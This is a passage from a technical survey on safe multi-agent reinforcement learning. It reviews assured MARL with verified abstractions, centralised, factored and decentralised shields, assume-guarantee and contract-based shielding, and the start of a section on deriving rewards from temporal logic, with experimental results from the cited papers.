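How agents communicate also affects how hard the problem is. Garrido-Merchán points out that a channel that makes all observations public turns the decentralised problem back into a centralised one. But Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) uses a model in which processes share what they know whenever they synchronise, and some arrangements that are undecidable in Pnueli and Rosner's model become decidable. A proof of hardness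 for robots that never exchange information may therefore not apply to robots that regularly meet and share what they know.

Running for an unlimited time adds a different kind of undecidability, which does not depend on having several agents. Bernstein and colleagues note that planning without a time limit is already undecidable for one agent with incomplete observations.

### Central control and fixed teammates

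An engineer can avoid many of these difficulties by having one controller receive all the information and make all the decisions, or by training only one agent while its teammates follow known, fixed policies.

| Difficulty | One controller that sees everything | One learner among fixed teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Many states | Remains | Remains |
| Many joint actions | Remains | Vanishes, because only the learner's actions are open |
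| Teammates that change | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Safe joint actions lost to separate permissions | Vanishes | Vanishes for the learner, whose shield can use the teammates' policies |
| Private observations | Vanishes | Becomes a one-agent problem, which is still hard if the teammates have hidden memories |

Finkbeiner and Schewe illustrate the benefit of fixed teammates with a ring in which the environment and five processes pass information in both directions. Synthesis for this ring is undecidable, but fixing the program of one suitable process makes it decidable.

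Central control brings all these benefits only if it continues after training. Suppose (1,0) and (0,1) both earn 10 at the doorway, and both are optimal. A central planner can choose either joint action. If the robots choose separately after training, robot 1 may follow (1,0) while robot 2 follows (0,1), and both enter. To avoid this, they need an agreed rule for breaking ties or a shared random signal.

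Garrido-Merchán recommends treating a fleet of warehouse robots as one agent if it already has a central scheduler. A multi-agent method would solve a harder problem than necessary. Treating the fleet as one agent isn't an option for delivery robots from different companies.

### Safe against whom?

For a team without a central controller, a safety requirement is incomplete unless it specifies what the other agents may do. There are three common ways to specify this.

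Under the adversarial reading, an agent must be safe whatever the others do. A proof of this still holds after any update to a teammate, or if a teammate breaks down or another company's robot takes its place. But the requirement can be very restrictive. At the doorway, the agent can only wait, and in the platoon, most cars cannot meet the requirement at all.

The cooperative reading requires safety only if the others keep to certain policies or promises. It permits (1,0), provided robot 2 waits. A single faulty robot can therefore invalidate the guarantee for the rest of the team. Engineers can also combine the two readings. Brorholt and colleagues let the environment control the front car of the platoon without restriction, but allow the other cars to rely on one another.

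The third reading, called rational verification, requires safety only at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. It suits agents that pursue their own interests competently, since a disaster that no sensible agent would cause may not be worth guarding against.

With the original rewards, the doorway has two equilibria in which the robots don't randomise, (1,0) and (0,1), and both are safe. In a third equilibrium, robot 1 enters with probability 1/6 and robot 2 with probability 5/18. Each robot then expects the same reward from entering as from waiting, so neither gains by changing, but they collide with probability 1/6 × 5/18, or about 4.6%. Since only some of the equilibria are safe, a safety proof has to specify which equilibria it covers.

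Brorholt and colleagues decided against this reading because learned agents do not always act optimally. Garrido-Merchán's monograph supports their caution with a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which shows that no learning rule without memory or randomness can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if it does not use the other agents' rewards. The objection is weaker for teams with a shared reward, where some learning methods provably converge, although not necessarily to the best equilibrium. Even there, a guarantee that holds only at an equilibrium gives no protection while the agents are still learning.

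## Can a simplified model make a team of learning agents checkable?

With three agents, the flag-collecting task has too many states to check exhaustively, but most of them differ only in details that hardly matter for safety, such as which square of a room a robot occupies. If robots can share squares, three of them can occupy a 50-square room in 50³ = 125,000 ways. A model that records only which room each robot is in merges all of these into one state.

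A smaller model of this kind is called an abstraction. A model checker may be able to check it, but the proof is useful only if it also holds in the detailed environment where the agents act.

### Check the plan, then learn the details

George Mason, Radu Calinescu and colleagues introduced assured reinforcement learning for a single agent in 2017. An engineer writes an abstract MDP by hand, with actions such as "go from the hall to room A". A model checker tests plans for this MDP against PCTL constraints, and the engineer picks one that passes. The agent then learns the individual steps by tabular Q-learning, with actions that would break the plan excluded. El Mqirmi and colleagues, who build on this method, note that it came with no proof that the handmade model preserves the constraints.

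Two groups extended the method to teams, and both called the result assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. El Mqirmi and colleagues, at Imperial College London, worked on the missing proof. A University of York group that included Calinescu tested the method on more tasks and with more learning algorithms, but relied on the engineer to get the model right.

### Replacing steps with options

The Imperial method replaces single actions with options. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a set of states where it ends. For example, the option "go to room A" ends when the robot is in room A, however many steps that takes.

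Options of different lengths are awkward for a team. If robot 1 needs 4 steps and robot 2 needs 15, robot 1 waits 11 steps so that both can choose their next options together. This wastes time, but it gives the model a clear sequence of joint decisions and keeps their number small.

The result is an abstract Markov game. Each of its states is a group of detailed states with the same labels, and the agents choose joint options instead of joint actions. The probability that a joint option o leads from group G to group G′ is

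P(G → G′ | o) = Σ w(s) P(s → G′ | o)

where the sum runs over the detailed states s in G, and w(s) is the weight of s within the group. An average like this can hide a danger. If an option leads to capture with probability 0.3 from half the states in a group and never from the other half, the average of 0.15 is wrong for all of them. The method therefore has to group only states that behave alike.

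### When are two states alike?

El Mqirmi and colleagues define "alike" through stutter bisimulation. Two states can share a group if they have the same labels and, for every joint action in either state, the other has a joint option that leads to each group with the same probability as that action. The option may pass only through the starting group and then the final one.

"Stutter" refers to steps that don't change the label. A robot that takes twelve steps to leave a room produces the labels "room, room, room, …, hall". The abstract game produces only "room, hall", and the definition treats the two sequences as equivalent.

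An algorithm can find the groups by refinement:

1. Put all states with the same labels in one group.
2. Look for a move that some states in a group can match and others cannot.
3. Split the group accordingly.
4. Repeat until no group needs splitting.

Suppose a gap in the floor divides room A, and only the eastern half has a door. All the squares start in one group, and the algorithm then separates the two halves.

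El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that two games related in this way satisfy the same formulas of weak PCTL, which is PCTL without "next" and without time limits on "until". So if P<0.15 (F captured) holds in the abstract game, it also holds in the original. This does not apply to a limit on the probability of capture within 20 steps, because the abstract game does not preserve the number of steps.

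The strict definition would also force robots to synchronise. Suppose a plan sends robot 1 from the hall to room A and robot 2 from the hall to room B. A state with robot 1 in room A and robot 2 still in the hall belongs to neither the starting group nor the final one, so both robots would have to enter their rooms in the same step. They could wait for each other, but a shield that enforced this would interfere constantly. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore relax the definition for the shield and let the robots change rooms at different steps.

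The relaxed version preserves fewer requirements. "Robot 1 stays out of room A until robot 2 has left it" no longer carries over, because it combines the labels of two robots under "until". El Mqirmi and colleagues state that "eventually" formulas still carry over, but this seems too broad for formulas that combine several robots' labels. If a plan tells two robots to swap rooms, robot 1 may arrive before robot 2 leaves, so both are in the same room even though the abstract plan never puts them there together.

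The paper's experiment avoids this problem because capture and arrival at the goal are permanent, so both are still visible when the joint option ends. The problem could be serious for a requirement that two robots never meet, since they could meet and separate before the option ends.

### One plan in a thousand

In the guarded flag-collection task from Mason's work, three agents collect up to six flags and then head for a goal area. Cameras watch four of the passages between halls and rooms. The risk of capture depends on how exposed an agent is. Between hall B and room B, for example, the risk is 0.15 in direct view, 0.10 in partial view and 0.05 when hidden. Entering and leaving the room in direct view carries a risk of 1 − 0.85² = 0.28. That is acceptable for agents 2 and 3, whose limit is 0.3, but not for agent 1, whose limit is 0.15.

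Nobody knows in advance which path a network will learn, so the method uses two abstract games. The "safe" game assumes that agents are in direct view at every camera, and Storm checks the capture limits on it. The "optimal" game assumes that the agents stay hidden, and Storm checks on it whether a plan can achieve enough. Strictly, the stutter bisimulation theorem does not cover the safe game, because the theorem requires equal probabilities and the safe game deliberately uses higher ones. The safety claim therefore also needs the argument that a real agent is never easier to catch than the modelled one. This argument is reasonable here, provided the highest detection probabilities are right.

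El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and checked them with Storm. Only one met all the constraints, which included a probability of at least 0.8 that all three agents reach the goal and an expected team reward of at least 7, counting 1 for each flag and each arrival. If one policy in 1,000 is acceptable on average, a new batch of 1,000 would contain none about 37% of the time, so an empty batch would not mean that no acceptable policy exists. The number of possible policies also grows exponentially with the number of states, so generating them blindly is unlikely to work for much larger teams.

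Each agent then trained its own deep Q-network for 20,000 episodes, while a shield held the team to the chosen plan. If an action would have departed from the plan, the agent stayed where it was and received a reward of −1. It received +1 for each option it completed.

| | Capture, agent 1 | Capture, agent 2 | Capture, agent 3 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Below 0.15 | Below 0.3 | Below 0.3 | At least 7 |
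| Storm's result for the plan | 0 | 0.297 | 0.176 | 7.80 |
| Trained with the shield | 0 | 0.118 | 0.052 | 7.70 |
| Trained on the plan, no shield | 0 | 0.126 | 0.053 | 7.55 |
| Deep Q-learning without a plan | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 5.33 |
| Random actions, shield on | 0 | 0.104 | 0.074 | Not reported |
| Random actions, no shield | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.519 | Not reported |

The shield made the most difference during training. Without it, the agents reached an unsafe state in 61% of the episodes, and with it they never did. "Unsafe" means any state that violates the chosen plan, so the 61% is not a capture rate. The rows for random actions better indicate the physical risk to an untrained team. An agent acting at random was caught about half the time without the shield, and at most about a tenth of the time with it.

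By the end of training, this difference had almost disappeared. The agents trained on the plan without a shield also met the limits. So did the agents trained with deep Q-learning and no plan, but mainly because they did not try to collect all the flags. Agent 2 in that team never reached the goal. After training, the plan's clearest benefit was that agents trained on it completed their task.

### What holds once the shield is off?

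El Mqirmi and colleagues claim formal guarantees for both training and testing, but they switch the shield off for testing, reasoning that the agents have learned which actions to avoid. Penalizing those actions does not rule them out, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues keep their shields active after training. The capture probabilities of 0, 0.118 and 0.052 are therefore measurements rather than formal guarantees.

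These measurements are good. El Mqirmi and colleagues trained the team five times and ran each final policy 10,000 times, so the sampling error for agent 2 is well below one percentage point. The figures are far from the limit of 0.3 and close to what the optimal game predicts if every run ends in capture or at the goal, about 0.117 for agent 2 and 0.058 for agent 3. This closeness to the prediction suggests that the agents learned to stay hidden.

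However, the agents may handle unusual situations badly. Agent 3 reached the goal in only 87% of the test runs, compared with 94% in the optimal game. The cameras caught it in 5%, and in about 7% it neither arrived nor was caught. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that captures were too rare in training for the remaining agents to learn what to do after losing a teammate. An agent that hasn't learned this merely fails to arrive in this task, but in another it might do something dangerous, and a test average could hide that. Leaving the shield on after training would keep the protection it gave the agents.

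Using the method also requires knowing a good deal about the environment. El Mqirmi and colleagues say that for this task, the layout of the rooms and the bounds on the cameras' detection probabilities are enough. However, their general algorithm takes the detailed Markov game as input, and they list a more efficient implementation as future work. Each agent's policy also takes the full state as input, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when agents have only their own observations.

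Finally, the method applies only to fully cooperative tasks, where the abstract reward does not depend on which agent picks up a flag. A team with competing interests would need a different model and an account of what the other agents may do.

### The York version

In *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) had two simulated robots patrol a nuclear plant. The robots had to visit each of six rooms at least three times. One room was radioactive, and each visit carried a risk of damage between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the route.

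The engineer describes the rooms, routes and visit counts in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker like Storm. For battery use, the model assumes the longest distance between two rooms. PRISM then constructs plans with the best possible trade-offs between battery use and risk. This is more practical than generating 1,000 plans and checking whether any of them passes. The engineer chooses a plan, and the method removes actions that conflict with the plan from the robots' options.

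"Risk" here is the sum of the risks of all visits. For three visits by the safest route, the sum is 0.09, while the exact probability of damage is 1 − 0.97³ = 0.087. The sum is never less than the probability, so keeping the sum below a limit also keeps the probability of damage below that limit.

The robots trained for 200 episodes. Without constraints, they needed more than 150 to complete the patrol consistently. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but used too much battery. The constrained robots learned the patrol faster, never exceeded the risk limit of 0.20, and soon met the battery limit too.

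A doctoral thesis extends this work. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, tests the method on three further radiation maps, with five training runs for each experiment. On the first map, with a risk limit of 10%, the constrained team stayed at about 7% throughout training, while the unconstrained team repeatedly broke the limit, even late in training. On the second map, with a limit of 20%, Riley compared three learning algorithms:

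| Algorithm | How it learns | Battery left (both robots added) | Final risk | Last episode with an empty battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Each robot ignores the other's actions | 64% | 15% | 130 |
| Team-Q | Robots learn the value of joint actions | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | Each robot adjusts a randomised policy | 68% | 11% | 100 |

All three algorithms stayed within the limit, so the engineer can choose one for its other strengths. On the third map, the team had two light robots and one better protected against radiation. PRISM's plan sent the protected robot almost exclusively to radioactive areas and gave the long journeys to the light ones. The total risk was mostly between 8% and 15%, again with a limit of 20%.

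The deep-learning version used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for training policy networks. Three agents had to collect at least six of nine flags while keeping their detection risk below 30%. The verified plan allowed for seven flags, and in all five runs the team eventually learned to collect seven. It never exceeded the risk limit.

Removing forbidden actions has an advantage over penalising them, because the restriction can stay in place after training and stop a robot from returning to those actions. But the York method lacks a proof that the abstract model matches the detailed environment. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may fail if the model does not capture the problem properly.

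PRISM also verifies only one plan, and the robots may act outside it. The risk on the third map varied from episode to episode, so the robots were evidently not just repeating a fixed sequence of moves. If a plan includes three visits to a radioactive room, a robot that is still exploring might make a fourth. A full guarantee would have to cover the riskiest behaviour that the remaining actions allow, which is what Heck and colleagues compute for their shields. The robots in the York experiments never exceeded their limits, but this is again a measurement rather than a guarantee.

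### When the building changes

A verified plan becomes unreliable if a wall collapses or the engineer discovers a mistake in the model. The engineer then has to correct the model and find a new plan, and the agents have to learn again. Riley offers two ways to shorten this process.

Partial policy reuse compares the old plan with the new one and keeps the Q-values for the parts that haven't changed. Riley tested it on a search-and-rescue task with two robots, seven rooms and six flags, in which new passages had opened and others had been blocked. The values for three rooms were still usable, so the number of states to learn fell from 264 to 131.

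| | First found all six flags | Found them reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | Episode 450 | Episode 1,000 |
| With partial policy reuse | Episode 150 | Episode 350 |

Riley calls this an ideal setup because the old and new plans had a lot in common. If the plans do not overlap, the method saves nothing. It also works only for values stored in a table, since an engineer cannot remove the entries for one room from a neural network.

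Adaptive constraints automate the correction while the agents keep learning. When an agent detects a change that is missing from the model, the system temporarily restricts the team to unaffected areas, updates the model and reruns the verification. If this produces a safe plan, the team adopts it. Otherwise, the restrictions stay in place. Riley describes the results for agents that discover unknown areas as preliminary.

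The agents must be able to perceive both goals and risks, which Riley acknowledges is a large assumption. A robot with a radiation sensor might satisfy it, but a robot that can't detect unstable ground before falling through it does not. Until an agent notices a change, the team keeps following a plan based on the old model.

### What later methods kept

COOL-MC, published a year after the Imperial paper, checks the trained network instead of an abstract plan. This avoids the uncertainty about testing but brings back the problem of too many states. Brorholt and colleagues, and Adalat and colleagues, keep the idea of restricting agents while they learn, but they build the guarantee from separate parts for the agents instead of verifying one plan for the whole team. Adalat and colleagues replace the single joint plan with proved obligations between agents. Belardinelli co-wrote both their paper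 and the Imperial paper.

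## Can each agent in a team have its own shield?

A team of agents can share a central shield, which checks their joint action at every step, or each agent can have its own shield, which lists the actions it may take. A central shield needs constant communication with the whole team and soon becomes too large to compute as agents are added. Individual shields work without communication, but they can be as restrictive as the cautious rule that kept both robots waiting at the doorway. The methods developed since 2021 each remove some of these drawbacks but usually introduce new ones.

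### From one shield for the team to one for each region

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) adapted the single-agent method of Alshiekh and colleagues to teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They describe their work as the first to provide safety guarantees for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their central shield receives the joint action the agents have chosen. If that action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changed gets a penalty.

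In their example, a blue robot and an orange robot move along a corridor of six cells. The shield's model records only the distance between the robots, not their positions. Suppose orange is directly to the right of blue. They would collide if orange moved left while blue stayed, if blue moved right while orange stayed, or if both moved towards each other. When orange tries to move left and blue stays, the shield makes orange stay too and gives it a penalty of 1.

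A coarse model like this omits much physical detail but must still cover every agent, and ten robots can stand on 100 squares in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also propose factored shielding, which divides the state space into regions and builds a shield for each. Two robots can stand in a 3 × 3 region in only 72 ways. A robot that drives from one region to the next leaves the first shield and joins the second. Robots still don't have their own shields, because each regional shield acts jointly on all the robots in its region.

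Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the shield on one side of a border between regions has no information about the other side. It may therefore reject a safe crossing, leaving robots stuck or making them take extra steps. Regions also help only while the robots are spread out. Brorholt and colleagues note that the gain in scalability largely disappears once many agents interact.

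Xiao and colleagues replace the fixed regions with shields that merge when agents come close and split again when they separate. The merged shield covers both sides of what would have been a border. However, it checks only k steps ahead, and Brorholt and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee lasting safety. Suppose two trains approach each other on a single track, and each needs eight steps to stop. A shield that checks five steps ahead lets them continue until the collision is five steps away, when they can no longer stop in time. A larger k would solve this case, but an engineer would need to know how far ahead an accident can become unavoidable. The safety game for a single agent determines this by running until no more states drop out.

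Brorholt and colleagues describe two other methods that work at run time. The first, which needs a central controller, simulates the team's next step and switches some agents to a backup policy if the team could not recover from the resulting state. In the second, nearby agents exchange their planned routes for the next k steps and settle conflicts by an agreed order of priority, which requires instant communication. Both methods assume that the environment is deterministic.

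### Splitting a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents a method that removes the need for agents to communicate. According to Adalat and colleagues, the method starts with a central shield and, for each situation, picks one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions one at a time to the agents' separate lists of allowed actions, and keeps an addition only if every combination of listed actions is still safe.

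At the doorway, the method starts with both robots waiting, which is safe. It can add "enter" to robot 1's list of allowed actions because robot 2 still has to wait. It then can't add "enter" to robot 2's list, because both robots could enter together. If the method had started with robot 2, only robot 2 would have been allowed to enter. The team earns 10 when robot 1 enters but only 6 when robot 2 does, so the order in which the method tries additions can reduce the team's reward by 4.

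After an addition, each agent must also be able to work out which state the central shield is in. For example, permission for robot 2 to enter once robot 1 has gone through is useful only if robot 2 can detect that robot 1 has gone.

An agent's shield sometimes needs memory because the agent's current observation provides almost no information. Yang and Yoshida (2026) give an extreme example in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, with two blind robots whose observations never change. A shield without memory would have to permit the same actions at every step. Yang and Yoshida specify a sequence of three safe moves that brings both robots to their targets, so each robot's shield only has to track which step it has reached.

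In general, each agent's local shield keeps a list of all the situations the team could be in, given what the agent has observed so far. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable in all of these situations. If no such action exists, the shield reports failure.

The next table shows results for a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where the robots chose at random among their permitted actions. The cautious shield keeps robots in safe states but often forces them to stand still. The permissive shield distinguishes more situations, so it allows more moves. No robots collided under either shield.

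| Robots | How far each can see | Collisions without a shield | All arrived, cautious shield | All arrived, permissive shield | Permissive shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 72.7% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 72.7% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Blind | 72.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 96.9% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 96.9% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

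The last column matters as much as the absence of collisions. A shield fails when it has no action left that it can guarantee is safe, but a real robot still has to do something. With three robots that each see one cell, the shield failed in 41% of the runs. The cautious shield never failed, but hardly any of its robots arrived.

Yang and Yoshida also trained two robots on a 3 × 3 grid with tabular Q-learning. The shielded robots never collided, even early in training, and those with the permissive shield reached their targets most often.

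### Promises in a fixed order

Both constructions begin with a model of the whole team, and that model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues instead give each agent a model that contains only the variables it can observe, and make up for the missing information with guarantees about how the other agents will behave.

In their platoon of ten cars, car 1 is at the back and car 10, which the environment controls, is at the front. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, it brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes its speed by at most 2 metres per second.

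A car in the middle has no safe shield of its own, because it cannot prevent a crash from behind. The solution starts with the one car that nobody can hit from behind:

1. Car 1 needs no promises. An ordinary shield on its three variables keeps the gap to car 2 between 0 and 200 metres, whatever car 2 does.
2. Car 2 can now rely on car 1 not to hit it. The synthesis deletes every such crash from car 2's model, and a safe shield exists for what remains.
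3. Car 3 relies on car 2 in the same way, and so on up to car 9.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning. Brorholt and colleagues write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G", which turns the platoon into a chain:

⟨true⟩ car 1 ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ car 2 ⟨G₂⟩, ⟨G₂⟩ car 3 ⟨G₃⟩, …

The chain of shields is sound because each shield is computed in a model where the earlier agents may behave in any way that meets their guarantees. With their shields on, the real earlier agents behave only in those ways, and removing possible behaviours from a safe system cannot make it unsafe. The order matters because each guarantee depends only on guarantees already proved.

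Individual shields take far less time to compute than a central one. For a platoon of three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the synthesis of a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. At that rate, the synthesis would have taken more than 16 days. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the individual ones took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and since the cars are alike, all nine can use copies of it.

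Someone still has to choose the promises, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". In the platoon, the promises follow directly from the safety requirement. A second case study, a chemical plant with ten storage units, needed an extra promise. The last two units must never run empty, because they supply the plant's consumers. But unit 9 cannot buy enough from its outside provider to meet peak demand, so it depends on the units that feed it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore added a promise for every unit that it would not run empty, and synthesis took less than a second.

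The shields also allow the agents to be trained one at a time, a method called cascading learning. A shielded car is affected by the car ahead but no longer by the one behind. So car 9 learns first, car 8 then learns behind the finished car 9, and training continues towards the back. Each car learns among the final versions of all the cars that can affect it, which removes the problem of changing teammates. The promises run in the opposite direction to the training, from back to front.

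Each car minimises only its own cost, however, so the team may do worse than it could with full coordination. Brorholt and colleagues prove only that any alternative would raise at least one agent's cost, provided each agent finds its best policy and that policy is unique.

Lower scores are better in both the platoon and the chemical plant. The platoon's score is the sum of the gaps between cars over 100 seconds. Cascading learning scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. A single learner that controlled all nine cars hardly improved on random driving behind shields, which scored 71,871. The best run of MAPPO, a widely used deep-learning method for teams, scored 16,854 without a shield, but its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Other MAPPO runs scored above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for safety violations. In the chemical plant, cascading learning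 scored 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for the single learner.

These results are weaker evidence for cascading learning than the synthesis times are for the shields. The cascading agents learned with a method that divides the state space into cells, while MAPPO used neural networks with default settings, so cascading was not the only difference between them. The shields do not depend on the learning method and would also work with a deep network.

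### Promises that rely on one another

An ordered chain needs a first agent that can meet its guarantee without help. Suppose two robots carry a beam that slides off if one end drops before the other. Neither robot can guarantee that the beam stays level if the other is free to do anything, so neither can be first in the chain.

Letting each robot simply assume the other will keep its promise would be a mistake. Robot 1 could promise to hold its end up as long as robot 2 does, and robot 2 could promise the same about robot 1. If both let go at once, the beam falls even though neither robot has broken its promise.

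Adalat and colleagues allow promises to depend on one another but check them all together. A contract in their method consists of one promise per agent, written as an LTL safety formula. The promises together have to imply the team's safety requirement. The check then works like the safety game for a single agent, with one change:

1. Turn each promise into a monitor, and pair every state of the environment with every combination of monitor positions.
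2. Start with the set W of all these pairs.
3. Keep a pair only if no monitor shows a broken promise and each agent can have a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads only to pairs in W.
4. Repeat until W stops shrinking. The contract is certified if the starting pair is still in W.

The lists from the last round become the agents' shields. If several sets of lists would work, the method prefers the ones with the most actions.

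This avoids the mistake with the beam because each round of reasoning goes one step forward in time. If no agent has broken a promise so far, the team is in W. Every combination of permitted actions then leads to another state in W, where no promise is broken, so by induction the team stays in W at every step. No agent's good behaviour depends on another's at the same moment, because the check covers every combination of their permitted actions. For the beam, the lists could require both robots to hold until they reach the drop-off point and both to lower there.

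At the doorway, the promise "robot 2 always waits" recovers the joint action worth 10. The promise "robot 1 always waits" is also a safe contract, but under it the team earns at most 6. Both pass the check, so the team needs some way to find out which one lets it earn more.

It finds out by trial. A bandit algorithm, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, uses one certified contract for a block of five or ten episodes, records the team's return and then chooses again. After it has tried every contract in the library once, it picks the contract C with the highest value of

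average(C) + β √( log(1 + N) / N(C) )

where N(C) counts the blocks played under C, N is the total over all contracts (taken as at least 1), and β sets how much the algorithm favours contracts it has tried less often. Because the agents are still learning, old results say little about what a contract is worth now. The algorithm therefore multiplies all past counts and scores by 0.95 after each block, so a result loses half its weight after about 14 blocks.

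Every contract in the library has passed the check, so the team is safe whichever one the agents choose. However, the agents may switch contracts only between episodes, because in the middle of an episode the team could be in a state that the old contract covers and the new one does not.

### What contracts achieved in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants on six tasks. Eight had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two had contracts. The ordinary individual shields had to be safe whatever the teammates did.

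| Task | Agents | Requirement | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Strict individual shields possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | No deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | No failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector (routing) | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
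| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | Make way for a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | Keep the runner's way back open | 2 | 1 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until it gets there, the runner must always have a way back. If the holders may walk off at any time, the runner can stay safe only by never entering a doorway, so it cannot reach the goal. Under the certified contract, each holder must not leave its plate before the runner has finished, so the runner may go through.

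When the warehouse robots are in a narrow queue, an empty robot must not keep blocking a carrier, a robot with a requested shelf. But whether the empty robot can get out of the way in a given step also depends on what the carrier does, and none of its actions is safe against every action of the carrier. A contract can restrict both robots in the same step so that only compatible moves remain. In Connector, an agent cannot force a teammate off the agent's own reserved route, so the teammate has to guarantee that it will stay away.

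Where strict individual shields were possible, agents earned more reward with contracts than with those shields, and came close to the performance of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields, about an hour or less per run, not counting the time needed to search for the contracts. Each result comes from three runs.

It is unclear how much circular promises add to two earlier methods, the ordered rule and the method of Melcer and colleagues. Neither is among the 15 variants in the experiments. Melcer's method also recovers the better joint action at the doorway if it considers robot 1 first. In Pressure Plate, all the promises run from the holders to the runner, so an ordered chain could probably handle them too.

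The bandit also had few distinct options. In each task, the library kept at most two contracts stricter than the safety requirement itself, and it kept none in the warehouse task. The gains in reward are good evidence that certified promises help, but weaker evidence that it helps to choose among them during learning.

### What a contract requires

Adalat and colleagues assume that the shield's finite model of the environment includes every transition relevant to the promises and correctly records whether each relevant fact is true.

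Each agent must also be able to work out its own list of actions from the active contract and its own observations. This is easy for a robot that always waits. The runner's list in Pressure Plate may depend on whether a door is open, so the runner must be able to tell whether it is open. The agents don't need to communicate within an episode, but between blocks they have to agree on the next contract.

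The model also covers all agents and their monitors at once. Contracts restore coordination but don't prevent the growth in model size that the ordered rule was designed to avoid. Adalat and colleagues' platoon has two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20, compared with nine controlled cars, speeds from −10 to 20 and gaps of up to 200 in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon. The number of candidate contracts also grows with the number of agents. With 100 possible promises per agent, three agents have a million combinations, but the search considered at most 12,001.

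A theorem shows that the best safe behaviour remains available if some contract in the library permits it, but nothing guarantees that the search will find such a contract or that the bandit will settle on it.

### Teams that accept some risk

When outcomes depend on chance, a team may have to tolerate a small probability of failure. In the doorway problem, if robot 1 enters with probability p and robot 2 independently enters with probability q, they collide with probability pq. A 1% limit on collisions allows each robot to enter 10% of the time, which earns the team 1.24 on average. The same limit also allows robot 1 to enter every time and robot 2 to enter 1% of the time, which earns 9.7 on average.

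Pranger and Könighofer provide proofs for one version of this problem. Their tool can compute shields for stochastic multiplayer games in which a single player chooses the action in each state. The user names a coalition of players for the shield to guard, and the calculation assumes that all other players work together against that coalition. The computed risks are therefore correct for the worst case. As with a single agent, a threshold above zero limits the risk of each action, not the risk of the whole run.

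The calculation also assumes that the coalition's members follow a joint policy. The players move in turn, so the game does not directly represent two robots that choose at the same time. The experiments each had only one learner, so they did not test a team.

To obtain proofs about finished shields, Yang and Yoshida pass the shielded model to PRISM, which computes the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision and of a shield failure over all the policies that the agents might follow. For the blind robots, all four probabilities were zero. The result does not depend on what the agents have learned, but it requires a model small enough for PRISM to check.

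Liu and Li (2024), in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, provide a weaker guarantee. They check a model of warehouse robots with PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for games, and refine the model whenever the checker finds a counterexample. The robots then learn under a limit on expected cost, which constrains only the average. The proof therefore covers the model but not the learned policies. One of the verified formulas also requires only that the robots eventually reach a state labelled "safe", which would allow unsafe states on the way.

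For a single agent, the violation budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of a violation over a whole run, even when the probabilities are uncertain. A team would have to divide such a budget among its members, and under decentralised execution, no agent could see how much the others had used. Adalat and colleagues list probabilistic guarantees as future work.

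## Can a formal specification serve as the team's learning objective?

A shield stops agents from causing harm, but a team that never moves satisfies it. The incentive to do useful work comes from a reward function, which an engineer usually writes by hand. Researchers have tried to generate this reward from a temporal logic formula instead, so the agents learn to satisfy the formula.

### From a formula to a reward

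Take a robot that must visit room A, then room B, and never enter room C. In LTL, with ∧ for "and", the task is

F (A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C

The automaton for this formula changes position as the robot enters rooms:

| Position | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A | Needs B | No change | Failed |
| Needs B | No change | Done so far | Failed |
| Done so far | No change | No change | Failed |
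| Failed | No change | No change | No change |

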